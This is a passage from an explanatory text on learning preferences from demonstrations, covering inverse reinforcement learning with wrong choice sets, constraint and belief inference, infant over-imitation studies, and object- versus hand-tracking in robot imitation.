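Freedman and colleagues tested these mistakes in four simulated 20-by-20 grids. A simulated person had to cross a grid containing a goal and patches of lava, with a small penalty for every step. The person chose the best path from their actual choice set, and the learner inferred the reward using a different set. The researchers drew both sets at random from paths that would be best under some reward.

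The mistakes are classified by whether the learner's choice set had missing or extra options, and by whether the best path in either set was available to the person. The table gives the average regret, which is how much worse the learner did than one that knew the true choice set. A negative number means the mistake helped.

| Options the learner assumed | Was the best path available to the person? | Average regret |
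|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

Median regret was 0 in every class, which means many mistakes didn't change the learner's route in a way that mattered. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the largest being 24.7.

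The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the learner's set with the person's changes the sign of the regret but not its size, provided the person would choose the same path from either set. Freedman and colleagues use this to prove that the average regret is zero when both assignments of the sets are equally likely. But they usually aren't equally likely when the learner has the more capable body, because an engineer who bases the assumed choice set on what the learner can do will include too many options much more often than too few.

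In the worst class, the learner can infer the opposite of what the person wants. In one example, the person had only two paths, both poor, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The learner assumed a set of paths that left out the worse one and included shorter ones with less lava, so the person seemed to have picked the worst path available. The learner inferred that the person liked both lava and longer paths.

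A learner that adds false options but leaves out no real ones usually avoids such a complete reversal, because it can still compare the chosen path with the one the person rejected. When the garden is locked, there is no rejected path, because the detour was the only option. A learner that adds the shortcut then sees the demonstrator take the longest path in the set and may conclude that they like walking.

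Another experiment, on a fifth grid, used a more realistic mistake. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, since people tend to think of a goal as the place to finish. The learner also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person could physically have taken that path but hadn't thought of it. They took the best path they had considered, a long one through some lava. The learner misread this choice, with a regret of 0.666.

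### Assume too many options, or too few?

Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise engineers to assume a large choice set, since that makes the worst class less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They consider a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright but can't control the arm well enough to avoid spilling most of the coffee. A learner that assumes the person could have made any movement will infer that the person wanted to spill it.

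Jonnavittula and Losey's proof assumes a demonstrator who always picks the best option available to them. A learner that assumes the demonstrator had too many options can become certain of a false reward, while one that assumes too few at worst learns nothing, because a person with only one option would take it under any reward.

Waiting for people to show their other options is impractical. Even if someone could only tilt the cup or flip it over, and chose noisily with β at 5, 50 demonstrations would have at most a 29 percent chance of including a flip. Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate alternatives that the person could probably have produced with less care. They add small random errors to the recorded movement, remove some of the joystick inputs, or hold the inputs steadier. Most of these versions spill more coffee than the demonstration, so the learner infers that the person was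 trying to keep the cup upright.

In a test of the method, ten students used a two-axis joystick to teach a seven-joint arm three tasks. Something in each task hindered them from showing the movement they intended. The method estimated the intended reward more accurately than a learner that assumed the students could give any demonstration, and the robot using it came closer to the intended behaviour.

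But learning nothing is not always safe. In the garden, a learner that wrongly assumes the gate was locked learns nothing about the bed, so it keeps its belief at 0.1 and tramples the flowers. Comparing the recording with careless versions of the detour wouldn't help either. Those might include bumping into the hedge or wandering off the path, but not crossing the bed, so the learner still wouldn't learn anything about the flowers.

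The better advice depends on the demonstration. Assuming the demonstrator had more options than they did mostly wastes time if the recorded behaviour is acceptable but slow, as in the garden. But if that behaviour is a failure, as with the spilled coffee, the learner will repeat the failure.

The joystick method of Li and colleagues also assumes that the demonstrator chose from a small set of options. In their simplest test, the demonstrator can't move diagonally and walks along the top and right edges of a grid. The learner can move diagonally, and it finds the diagonal path. Every other method Li and colleagues tried stayed on the demonstrated path. But the demonstrator wasn't avoiding the middle of the grid on purpose, so the test can't show how much worse the method does when its assumption is wrong.

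### Inferring what was off limits

Another approach assumes the goal is known and uses the detour to infer which places or actions were ruled out. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) looks for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. Under the Boltzmann model, ruling out a path removes its term from the sum over the choice set, so every remaining path becomes more likely. The best constraint therefore removes as much probability as possible without excluding anything the demonstrator did.

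In the garden, a walker who wants only to reach G quickly would take the shortcut 99.75 percent of the time. Ruling out either the flower bed or the gateway raises the probability of the detour from 0.25 percent to 100 percent, so the method can't distinguish between them. If it could rule out any set of cells, the most probable answer would be that every cell the demonstrator didn't enter was forbidden. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the next one barely improves the fit.

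From recordings of 16 volunteers walking across a room with an obstacle on the floor, the method correctly inferred that the obstacle's central area was off limits, but it also inferred three constraints that did not exist. In a simulated nine-by-nine grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly anyone heading for the goal would have made that move anyway.

Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behaviour that is "infeasible or prohibited", which causes difficulty when the learner has a different body. In their example, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine can't. Both constraints predict the car's behaviour equally well. A learner with a stronger engine should keep only the speed limit, but the method doesn't label which constraint comes from the law and which from the engine.

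The experiment with the volunteers suggests a way to tell these explanations apart. The researchers first learned how people crossed the room when it was empty, then looked for what had changed. If the demonstrator in the garden used the gate until somebody planted the bed, and has walked around since, the bed is a more likely reason than a missing key.

Later methods extend the idea to larger problems. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, allow for chance events and estimate how much risk the demonstrator tolerates. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to predict whether each state and action is allowed, so the method no longer needs a list of possible constraints or a model of the dynamics. They illustrate it with a demonstrator who takes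 the longer of two bridges because a lion occupies the shorter one. The learner doesn't know about the lion but concludes it should avoid the shorter bridge.

Anwar and colleagues report that their inferred constraints transfer to agents with different bodies. This helps if the constraint reflects a danger to everyone or something people want protected. But a robot that lions leave alone could use the short bridge, and a transferred constraint would stop it.

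*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) alternates between two steps. The first trains a policy to earn as much of the known reward as the current constraint allows. The second trains a classifier to distinguish the states this policy visits from the demonstrator's, and uses the classifier as the new constraint. The method therefore treats as forbidden the places where a reward-seeking learner goes and the demonstrator doesn't. In the garden, these would include the gateway, even if the demonstrator stayed out only because the gate was locked.

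Training such a policy may require trying unsafe behaviour. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by using only safe demonstrations. They learn a model of the dynamics from the recorded transitions and use it to generate nearby movements that would have earned more reward. They treat these movements as violations because the demonstrator didn't make them. They also use a condition from optimisation theory, which says that any small change to the demonstrator's path that would have earned more reward must violate a constraint.

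Using the demonstrator's own dynamics should help to distinguish actions they couldn't take from those they chose not to take. But if the demonstrator never tried the gate, the recordings don't show what would have happened. A model trained on them might predict that a step right from S works like any other step right, so a locked gate would be mistaken for a prohibition. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that actively gathers demonstrations to learn constraints, as Villin and colleagues do to learn rewards. It doesn't need examples of anyone breaking the constraints.

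All this depends on knowing the reward. If the demonstrator walked around the hedge because they enjoyed it, a method that assumes they wanted the shortest route will wrongly infer a constraint to explain the detour. A hard constraint can also overstate a preference. Someone who minds trampling the bed as much as walking 20 steps would trample it to avoid a 40-step detour, but a learner that has inferred a ban on the bed would take the detour.

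### Inferring what the demonstrator believed

The demonstrator may also have walked around an unlocked gate because they thought it was locked. The learner then has to explain the detour by what the demonstrator believed about the dynamics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) treats the reward, the real dynamics and the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics as unknown. The demonstrator's choices depend on the reward and their beliefs, while the results depend on the real dynamics. The method looks for the combination of all three unknowns that makes the observed choices and results most probable.

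Herman and colleagues tested their method on a simulated landscape made from satellite images, where a move succeeded 80 percent of the time on open ground and 30 percent of the time in forest. The demonstrator had to weigh shortcuts through the forest against longer but more reliable routes. The method used the demonstrator's choices as evidence about both the terrain's dynamics and the reward, and it needed far fewer recordings than methods that estimated the dynamics separately. But the researchers assumed the demonstrator knew the true dynamics, so the experiment didn't test whether the method could detect a false belief.

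When a learner estimates beliefs and rewards together, different combinations of the two can explain the same behavior. Someone may head for a place because they value it or because they wrongly think it is easy to reach. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that without some further restriction, a learner can't distinguish a truly high reward from "falsely optimistic dynamics". In the garden, a dislike of trampling flowers and a false belief that the gate is locked explain the detour equally well.

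Reddy, Dragan and Levine (*Where Do You Think You're Going?*, 2018) separate what people want from what they believe their actions will do by first watching them do tasks whose goals are known. The researchers look for the dynamics under which each person's actions would have been nearly optimal, then use those dynamics to infer the reward in new tasks. In the garden, an engineer could tell the demonstrator to reach G as fast as possible and ignore the flowers. If the demonstrator still avoids the shortcut, they probably think the gate is locked.

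One known task may not be enough, because the learner could explain any behavior by supposing the person thinks every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals. They can also assume that the person expects only outcomes that some action could really produce.

In a simulated grid, this two-stage method recovered accurate rewards from a demonstrator with false beliefs, while ordinary reward inference failed. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. In a second test, 12 people played a spacecraft-landing game. The dynamics inferred from their play had a slower game speed than the real ones, which fits their tendency to crash as if they had underestimated gravity. When a program translated each player's input into the action that would produce the result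 they seemed to expect, players landed successfully more often and crashed less.

### Can behaviour separate preferences from mistakes?

Each of these methods assumes something about how people turn their goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this assumption cannot be inferred from any amount of observed behaviour. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The learner sees only the resulting policy, and for any reward, some planner produces exactly that policy.

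In the garden, at least three strange explanations fit the detour perfectly:

- The walker wants nothing and would walk around the hedge whatever they wanted.
- The walker values each move they make for its own sake and never thinks ahead.
- The walker dislikes each of those moves and always does what they like least.

The usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, may not favour a realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They prove that, given a reasonable programming language, each strange explanation is close to the simplest possible, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. They conjecture that a realistic account takes a longer program, because it has to specify both what people want and how biased, forgetful or impatient they are.

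Preferring simple explanations also can't rule out the opposite of the truth. If a reward and a planner explain someone's behaviour, then the negative of that reward explains it equally well when paired with a planner that pursues the negative of the reward it is given. The second description is only slightly longer. In the Boltzmann calculation, this corresponds to changing β from 1 to −1. If the gate was open, a learner using β = −1 would take the detour as near-certain proof that the demonstrator doesn't mind about the bed.

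Watching the same person under different dynamics reduces the ambiguity between rewards discussed in the previous section, but this ambiguity can remain, because the strange explanations can fit what the person does in every situation. Asking the person doesn't remove it in principle either, since an answer is more behaviour, and the learner has to assume that people usually answer truthfully.

State matching avoids the problem, but it also copies the demonstrator's mistakes. A learner also ends up copying if it accepts the second strange explanation, that the demonstrator values each move for its own sake, because the reward then favours doing what the demonstrator did.

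Armstrong and Mindermann think inferring preferences may still be possible. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and these judgments often agree, so people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would let a learner infer the rest.

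They also suggest looking at how a decision comes about. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he is playing so confidently. She takes the same action either way, but a program that followed her reasoning step by step would reveal which goal she had. For a human Alice, somebody would first have to work out what the activity in her brain means.

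In a particular case, an engineer may need only a weak assumption. In the garden with the gate known to be open, the learner chooses the detour as long as β is above about 0.19. At that value, a person who doesn't care about the flowers would use the gate about three times out of four, so the engineer needs to assume only that such a person would use it at least that often.

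## How people copy a demonstration they could improve on

Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that people's shared assumptions about reasonable behaviour would help a learner tell preferences from mistakes. Psychologists have looked for such assumptions in children barely a year old by showing them an adult who does something in a harder way than necessary.

### A lamp switched on with the forehead

In 1988 Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-old infants an adult who leaned forward and switched on a light by pressing it with his forehead. A week later, two thirds of them did the same, although using a hand would have been easier. In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király asked whether infants would still copy the head action if the adult had no better option.

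The demonstrator pretended to be cold, put on a blanket, and pressed a lamp with her forehead. Some infants saw her hold the blanket closed with both hands as she did this, while others saw the blanket hanging loosely and her hands free on the table. When the infants got the lamp a week later, 9 of the 13 who had seen her hands free pressed it with their heads (69 percent), compared with 3 of the 14 who had seen her holding the blanket (21 percent).

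Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants had considered what the adult could have done. If her hands were full, using her head made sense for her but was unnecessary for them. If her hands were free, she had passed up the obvious method, so using her head presumably had some advantage. On this reading, the blanket limited her options as the locked gate did.

But all the infants also touched the lamp with their hands, so those who copied the head action were adding it to the easy method. An infant loses very little by trying both methods, but a robot that tries both routes through the garden will trample the flowers.

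### Posture or distraction

In 2011, Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation called motor resonance, in which seeing an action activates the infant's own programme for it if the two are similar enough. Infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they lean forward to touch a lamp, and the adult had her hands on the table only when her hands were free.

*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes how Paulus and colleagues tested whether motor resonance or rational inference better explains infants' imitation. In one new condition, the adult rested her hands on the table while holding a ball in each. In another, her hands were free but up in the air. Infants copied the head action more often in the first condition, as motor resonance predicts and rational inference does not.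 In a later experiment, the lamp's position let infants lean forward without using the table for support, and the difference between conditions disappeared.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the odd sight of an adult suddenly wrapping herself in a blanket distracted infants from what she did with her head. They had the adult put the blanket on at the start of a five-minute warm-up game, in which she kicked a ball because her hands were busy, so the infants were used to the blanket by the time she pressed the lamp. Of these infants, 73 percent copied the head action, compared with 29 percent when she put the blanket on just before the demonstration.

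This is hard to explain by posture, since her hands were not on the table. It is also hard to explain by the original account, because the infants had longer to notice that she couldn't use her hands. The reverse test was less conclusive. When the adult's hands were free but two red smiley faces stood on the table, 53 percent of infants copied her, a rate not reliably different from that in either original condition.

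The original account could be defended against almost any result with replies such as that an adult who keeps her hands wrapped up through a whole ball game seems to be doing it by choice. Király, Csibra and Gergely, who include two of the three researchers behind the original experiment, similarly concede in *Beyond rational imitation* that their earlier explanation was close to unfalsifiable, because it treated both copying and not copying as signs of the same rational principle.

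### Being shown, or just looking on

Király and colleagues now give more weight to teaching. In the original experiment the adult addressed the infant, and they think this led infants to expect a lesson about how to use an unfamiliar object. When her hands were full, the lesson was that touching the lamp turns it on. When her hands were free, her use of her head still needed explaining, so infants concluded that one is supposed to touch the lamp with the head.

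To test this, they repeated the experiment in two ways. In one, the adult called the infant by name and made eye contact. In the other, she came in and ignored the infant, who was playing about two metres away, then used a buzzer to draw attention before she pressed the lamp. Infants watched for about as long in both. When she addressed them, 65 percent copied the head action if her hands were free and 24 percent if they were full. When she ignored them, the figures were 29 and 44 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

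The demonstrator was also absent when the infants who had merely looked on got the lamp, so perhaps they had nobody to please. A second experiment makes that explanation unlikely. Among infants she had addressed a week earlier, half copied her when she was away and 69 percent when she was there, a difference that could also be due to chance. But only 1 infant in 14 copied her if she had stopped just short of the lamp and it hadn't lit up. The infants evidently saw the head action as a way of achieving something.

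The infants also copied the movement loosely, which doesn't look like automatic copying. Of the 28 who used their heads in the first experiment, only 3 began with the forehead. Others used the mouth, nose or cheek, or just brought their heads close.

This suggests that when the learner is a machine, it matters whether the demonstrator was performing for it. Someone filmed on an ordinary walk may go around the hedge out of habit, but someone who says "watch this" and then walks past an open gate to go around it more probably wants the learner to do the same.

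### How well the lamp result holds up

Heimann and colleagues tried to replicate the original result with 63 children, some in a laboratory and others at home or in day care. They found no difference. The table gives the number of infants who copied the head action in each experiment.

| Experiment | Adult's hands free | Adult's hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 9 of 13 (69%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
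| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Beisert and colleagues, infants used to the blanket | not tested | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Beisert and colleagues, smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 (53%) | not tested |
| Király and colleagues, adult addresses the infant | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Király and colleagues, infant looks on | 5 of 17 (29%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
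| Heimann and colleagues | 12 of 26 (46%) | 17 of 37 (46%) |

In the three experiments that followed the original procedure most closely, 68 percent of infants copied an adult whose hands were free, and 24 percent copied one whose hands were full. So the effect seems real under those conditions, though its cause is disputed.

In the failed replication, the adult covered her hands but didn't shiver or say she was cold, as the adult in the original study had. This may matter because it gave infants less reason to think she needed to hold the blanket. Norbert Zmyj and colleagues had earlier found that 12-month-olds copied selectively only if the adult's hands were tied to the table, not if they were just covered. But the omission can't be the whole explanation, because Paulus and colleagues also left out the shivering and the mention of being cold, and they found the original difference.

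In *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, Paulus (2012) also doubts that infants have the abilities the original account requires. They would have to judge what another person can do, relate that person's body to their own, and imagine what the person might have done instead. He cites a study in which two-and-a-half-year-olds had trouble choosing the right helper, such as a tall person rather than a short one to reach a high cupboard. Choosing a helper may be harder than noticing that someone's hands are full, so the study doesn't settle what infants can do. But any learner that reasons about a demonstrator's options needs some version of these abilities, which evidently take people years to develop fully.

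### Useless steps on a puzzle box

Older children will copy steps even when they can see the steps do nothing. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) compared 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda with 16 Scottish nursery children aged three and four.

A demonstrator showed the participants how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first removed a bolt on top and poked the stick into the hole beneath it, where it only hit a barrier. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front, put the stick into a second hole and pulled out the reward. One box was opaque, and the other was identical but transparent, so anyone could see that poking the stick into the top did nothing. Half of each group started with the opaque box and half with the transparent one.

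The table gives the median share of pokes that went into the useless top hole.

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the routine when the box was opaque and they couldn't see how it worked, then mostly dropped the useless step when the box was clear. Those who started with the clear box generally kept skipping the step with the opaque one, so they seem to have remembered what they had learned. The children copied the useless step with both boxes.

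With only six chimpanzees and eight children in each order, the exact percentages mean little, but the contrast is large. The chimpanzees tended to open the door the way they had seen it done, by lifting or sliding it, though either worked, so an inability to copy doesn't explain the contrast. In separate tests they usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that couldn't, which suggests they understood why the top hole was useless.

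### Why children keep the useless steps

Psychologists call this behaviour over-imitation. One explanation is that copying everything is sensible because many man-made objects work in ways a child can't see, so a step that looks pointless may matter. Derek Lyons and colleagues argued in 2007 that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on an object as part of how it works. But Király and colleagues report that four-year-olds in that study left out steps that broke the rule that one thing must touch another to affect it.

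Other results suggest that beliefs about causes affect what children copy. According to *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, children copy more useless steps if the same tool performs the useful ones, and if they have already failed at the task. Both make the useless steps seem more likely to matter. Conversely, a 2011 study by Pinkham and Jaswal found that infants who already knew how to work an object didn't adopt a less efficient method, even when an adult deliberately showed it to them.

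Mistaken beliefs about causes can't explain all copying of useless steps, though. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* notes that adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do, and adults presumably understand the tools better. Ben Kenward reported in 2012 that preschoolers repeated steps they had already found unnecessary, and expected others to perform them too. Those children seem to have seen the steps as a convention, like using cutlery when fingers would do.

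A third explanation is that children copy people to get on with them. In a 2011 experiment by Nielsen and Blank, four-year-olds watched one adult use an apparatus with useless steps and another use it without them. The children copied fewer useless steps when the efficient adult handed them the apparatus. But they still copied some, which suggests pleasing the person in front of them was only part of the reason.

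Horner and Whiten tried to remove this motive by sending the experimenter out of the room and telling children that nobody could see them, but the children still copied the useless step. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. Visitors watched someone who looked like another visitor open it using some unnecessary steps. Most of the children and adults who then tried the box copied all of those steps, although nobody had set out to teach them and they didn't know they were in an experiment.

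*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally at first, but preferred the kind ones once they knew there was more than one way to do the task. Children may therefore copy by default when a task is unfamiliar, and be influenced more by social preferences once they know they have a choice of methods.

Children also pay attention to whether a step was deliberate. Horner and Whiten contrast their result with a 2001 study by Want and Harris, in which three-year-olds left out a useless action after the demonstrator had said "Oops" about it. In Horner and Whiten's study, the demonstrator repeated the useless step three times before the children's first attempt and never suggested that it was a mistake.

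### Whether copying served the demonstrator

People seem to combine copying with inference. They copy more when they don't understand the task or when the demonstrator seems to be acting on purpose, and less when they can see that an action was accidental or constrained. A machine could be built to do the same, but these experiments don't show whether it would follow the demonstrator's wishes more often than one that used only one method.

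The demonstrators were following a script, and the person at the puzzle box did not say whether they wanted anyone to poke the stick into the top. Whether the children were right to keep the poking or the chimpanzees were right to drop it would depend on whether it was part of a ceremony or a habit. Horner and Whiten recorded which method each group used, but could not judge which group had done what the demonstrator wanted.

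A test would need demonstrators with real and varied reasons for taking the long way. Each would write down beforehand what they wanted a learner with different abilities to do. Researchers would then count how often copying and inference each led to that result.

The fact that people often copy also doesn't settle whether copying gives the demonstrator what they wanted. Horner and Whiten suggest that imitation may be so useful to humans that they often use it even when it is less efficient. But the child gets that benefit, by picking up skills and customs without having to work out the reasons for them. A robot sent through the garden is supposed to serve the person who showed it the way, and a habit that helps learners acquire a culture doesn't necessarily help them serve the demonstrator.

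## Which parts of a demonstration should be matched

The infants in Király and colleagues' experiment copied the head action loosely, matching only some features of the demonstration. State matching is also selective, because an engineer first has to decide what counts as the state.

It is easy to overlook the choice of what to match when the demonstrator and learner have similar bodies. Burnwal and colleagues distinguish demonstrators that differ from the learner only in their dynamics from those with a different morphology, whose states don't have the same components. In the second case, the learner can't match the full state, so the engineer has to find something the two bodies have in common.

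### An ant that follows a point

Liu and colleagues tested SAIL, their state-matching method, on an extreme case in which the demonstrator was a simulated point moving through a U-shaped maze and the learner was a four-legged ant. The ant's state consists of 30 numbers for positions and velocities, but the researchers matched only two, the x and y coordinates of its body. After a million training steps, the ant reached the other side of the maze in 80 percent of attempts.

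Matching the two coordinates fixes the ant's route but leaves its gait free. Leg angles could not have served as a target, because the demonstrator was a point with no legs. Matching only the final position would have let the ant take any route. Liu and colleagues chose the coordinates by hand, which was easy because they knew the task was to reach a place.

### What a description leaves free

Let φ(s) stand for the features of state s that the engineer decides to match. The share of discounted time that a policy spends with feature values z is

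ρ^φ(z) = sum of ρ(s) over all states s with φ(s) = z

If learner and demonstrator have the same ρ^φ, they earn the same return under every reward that depends only on φ(s). Removing a feature from φ cannot increase the total variation distance between their distributions, so matching gets easier, but the guarantee then covers fewer rewards.

Suppose the engineer in the garden example records only whether the walker is at G. If γ is 0.9 and the walker stays at G after arriving, the detour spends 0.9⁹, or 39 percent, of its discounted time there. A learner can match that exactly by waiting six steps at S and then crossing the flower bed. If the engineer also records whether the walker is on the flowers, this plan has a distance of about 0.04 from the demonstration, while the detour has a distance of 0. The five-step passage through the hedge also has a distance of 0 if the learner waits four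 steps first. Matching both features therefore rules out the bed and allows the harmless passage, which matching cells could not do. The pointless waiting comes from matching time as well as place, and an engineer who doesn't care about pace could stop matching time too.

### Tracking the hand or the object

For a robot that handles objects, the main choice is whether to match the motion of the person's hand or the motion of the object. Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm with a large four-fingered hand from one video per task in *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap*. Their system, Human2Sim2Robot, extracts the object's position and orientation in every frame and rewards the robot, in simulation, for moving the object the same way. It takes only one pose from the person's hand, the one just before the object starts to move, and uses it as a starting point for practice.

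On seven real tasks, such as pouring from a pitcher and putting a plate in a rack, this system's success rate was 55 percentage points higher than that of a robot that replayed the person's hand movements, shifted to fit the object's position. It was 68 points higher than that of a policy cloned from such replays. However, neither alternative involved practice in the robot's own body, so these comparisons don't show how much the choice of features contributed.

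Lum and colleagues came closer to testing this with an ablation on their hardest task, in which the robot had to pick up a plate lying flat. The plate was too large to grasp directly, so the person had first tilted it against a wall. When they added a reward for following the person's fingertips throughout, the robot learned more slowly and ended up no better. The robot also did well without copying the person's grip. The person lifted the plate with the ring and little fingers, while the robot tilted it with its ring finger and gripped it between two others.

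Matching even less of the demonstration failed. When the reward depended only on the plate's final pose, the robot kept trying to lift the plate straight off the table and never discovered that it could use the wall. The person presumably didn't care whether the plate tilted, but the robot learned from the intermediate poses how to do something it would not have found alone. A feature can be worth matching during training even if the demonstrator doesn't care about it.

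In *X-Sim*, Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025) also rewarded a simulated robot for reproducing an object's motion, then trained a policy that works from camera images. Across five real tasks, the policy made about 30 percent more progress on average than the methods it was compared with. This measure gives partial credit for approaching and grasping the object, so it is not a success rate. Replaying the hand's path relative to the object worked well in kitchen tasks, where person and robot moved in similar ways, but broke down in tabletop tasks, where the robot could not physically perform some of the person's movements.

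The contrast is starker with two hands and objects that open and close. In *DexMachina*, Mandi, Hou and colleagues (2025) simulated several robot hands that had to lift objects such as a waffle iron and work their lids. Hands that only copied the person's finger positions looked right but could at most lift the objects slightly. The researchers instead gave most of the reward for the object's motion and a little for resembling the person's movements and contacts. Early in training, an artificial force also moved the object along its path, then faded as the hands took over.

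Because resemblance had only a small weight, each hand could learn its own method. One hand model closed a notebook as the person did, holding it with the left hand and closing the cover with the right. A smaller model with fewer motors used both hands to hold the notebook and to close it. The large Allegro hand, which looks less human than most, was among the most capable.

### When the manner carries information

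Work on whole-body robots shows why discarding the person's movements altogether can be a mistake. *ResMimic* (Zhao, Ze and colleagues, 2025) started with a policy trained on about 42 hours of recordings to make a humanoid robot track human motion. It then trained a second policy to correct the robot's movements so that the object would also follow its recorded path. The table gives success rates in a different simulator from the one used for training. A trial succeeded if the object stayed close to its path and the robot kept its balance.

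| Task | Tracks the person only | Trained from scratch to track both | Motion tracker with object corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneel and lift a box | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Carry a box on the back | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Squat and lift a box | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| Lift a chair | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Tracking the person failed partly because the robot has different proportions. A pose that puts a person's hands on a box can leave the robot's hands beside it or, in simulation, inside it. But the robot that learned from scratch had the same rewards for body and object as the successful one, and it failed at everything. Unlike the successful robot, it could not already move like a person when it began training with a box.

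Zhao and colleagues also removed the reward for touching the object with the same body parts as the person. The robot then lifted the box with only its wrists and hands, which sometimes worked in the training simulator but failed in the second simulator and on the real robot. With the contact reward, it braced the box against its torso. The real robot could carry 4.5 kg this way, although its wrists are rated for about 2.5 kg. An engineer who dismissed the use of the torso as style would have lost the solution to a problem that didn't show up in the training simulator.

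More recent systems for robot hands have moved toward a similar compromise. *EgoEngine* (2026) uses the object's motion to set the main reward and to decide when an attempt has failed, and uses the person's hand motion as a soft guide. *HandMimicX* (2026) argues that the hand control in Human2Sim2Robot can produce degenerate hand shapes, and its own method keeps the person's hand pose at the moment of first contact. In grasping tests reported in *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), removing the reward for following the object made learning far slower, and removing the contact reward made it unstable.

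### A reward under another name

Tracking an object is still a form of state matching, since the recording supplies the target. But once the engineer has chosen the object, the features and their weights, the result is close to a hand-written reward. Lum and colleagues note that inferring a reward from human videos typically takes around 100 demonstrations, and that they need only one because they specify the form of the reward themselves.

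The formula lets the engineer decide how much an object's orientation counts relative to its position. It attaches three imaginary points to the object, each at a distance L from its centre along a different axis, and adds up how far each point is from where it was in the demonstration. Moving a mug sideways by x adds 3x to the error. Tipping it over by 90 degrees leaves one point in place and moves the other two by √2 · L each, adding about 2.8 · L. If the engineer sets L to 10 cm, a mug lying on its side therefore adds as much error as an upright mug about 9 cm out of place, but if L is 1 cm, it adds only as much as an upright mug about 9 mm out of place.

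A single video does not determine L. The tilt matters far more than 9 mm when the mug is full, but it may not matter at all to someone clearing away empty mugs. Reward inference can in principle learn such weights from demonstrations, but it faces the ambiguities already discussed, and many of its methods also start from an engineer's list of features. Much of the difference between the two approaches is therefore in who chooses the features and weights, and on what evidence.

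Object tracking also keeps more of the demonstration than its advocates sometimes suggest. Human2Sim2Robot follows the object's path frame by frame, so it fixes both the route and the pace. X-Sim gives the robot its next target only after it reaches the previous one, so the pace can vary. If a person carried a mug around a laptop because their arm couldn't reach over it, both systems would also take the mug around the laptop.

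### Too few features or too many

If the engineer leaves out a feature the demonstrator cares about, the robot can achieve a perfect score with a result the demonstrator would reject. If the robot matches only the cup's position, the cup can arrive in the right place on its side. If it also matches orientation, the cup can arrive upright but half empty, because a rigid cup's pose doesn't include the coffee in it. A robot that tracks only the cup can also keep it clear of a laptop while knocking the laptop off the table with its elbow.

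Matching too many features of a demonstration rules out harmless differences and may set conflicting targets. *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning* (2026) shows a humanoid whose feet slide across the floor when it copies a person's poses without regard to contact. The robot can't keep both the poses and the firm footing, so someone has to decide which matters more. After a correction that kept the feet from sliding, the median error of policies trained to track the motions fell from 106 to 86 mm. In *Retargeting Matters* (2025), the choice of method for translating human poses to a robot made a large difference to performance on 7 of 21 human motions.

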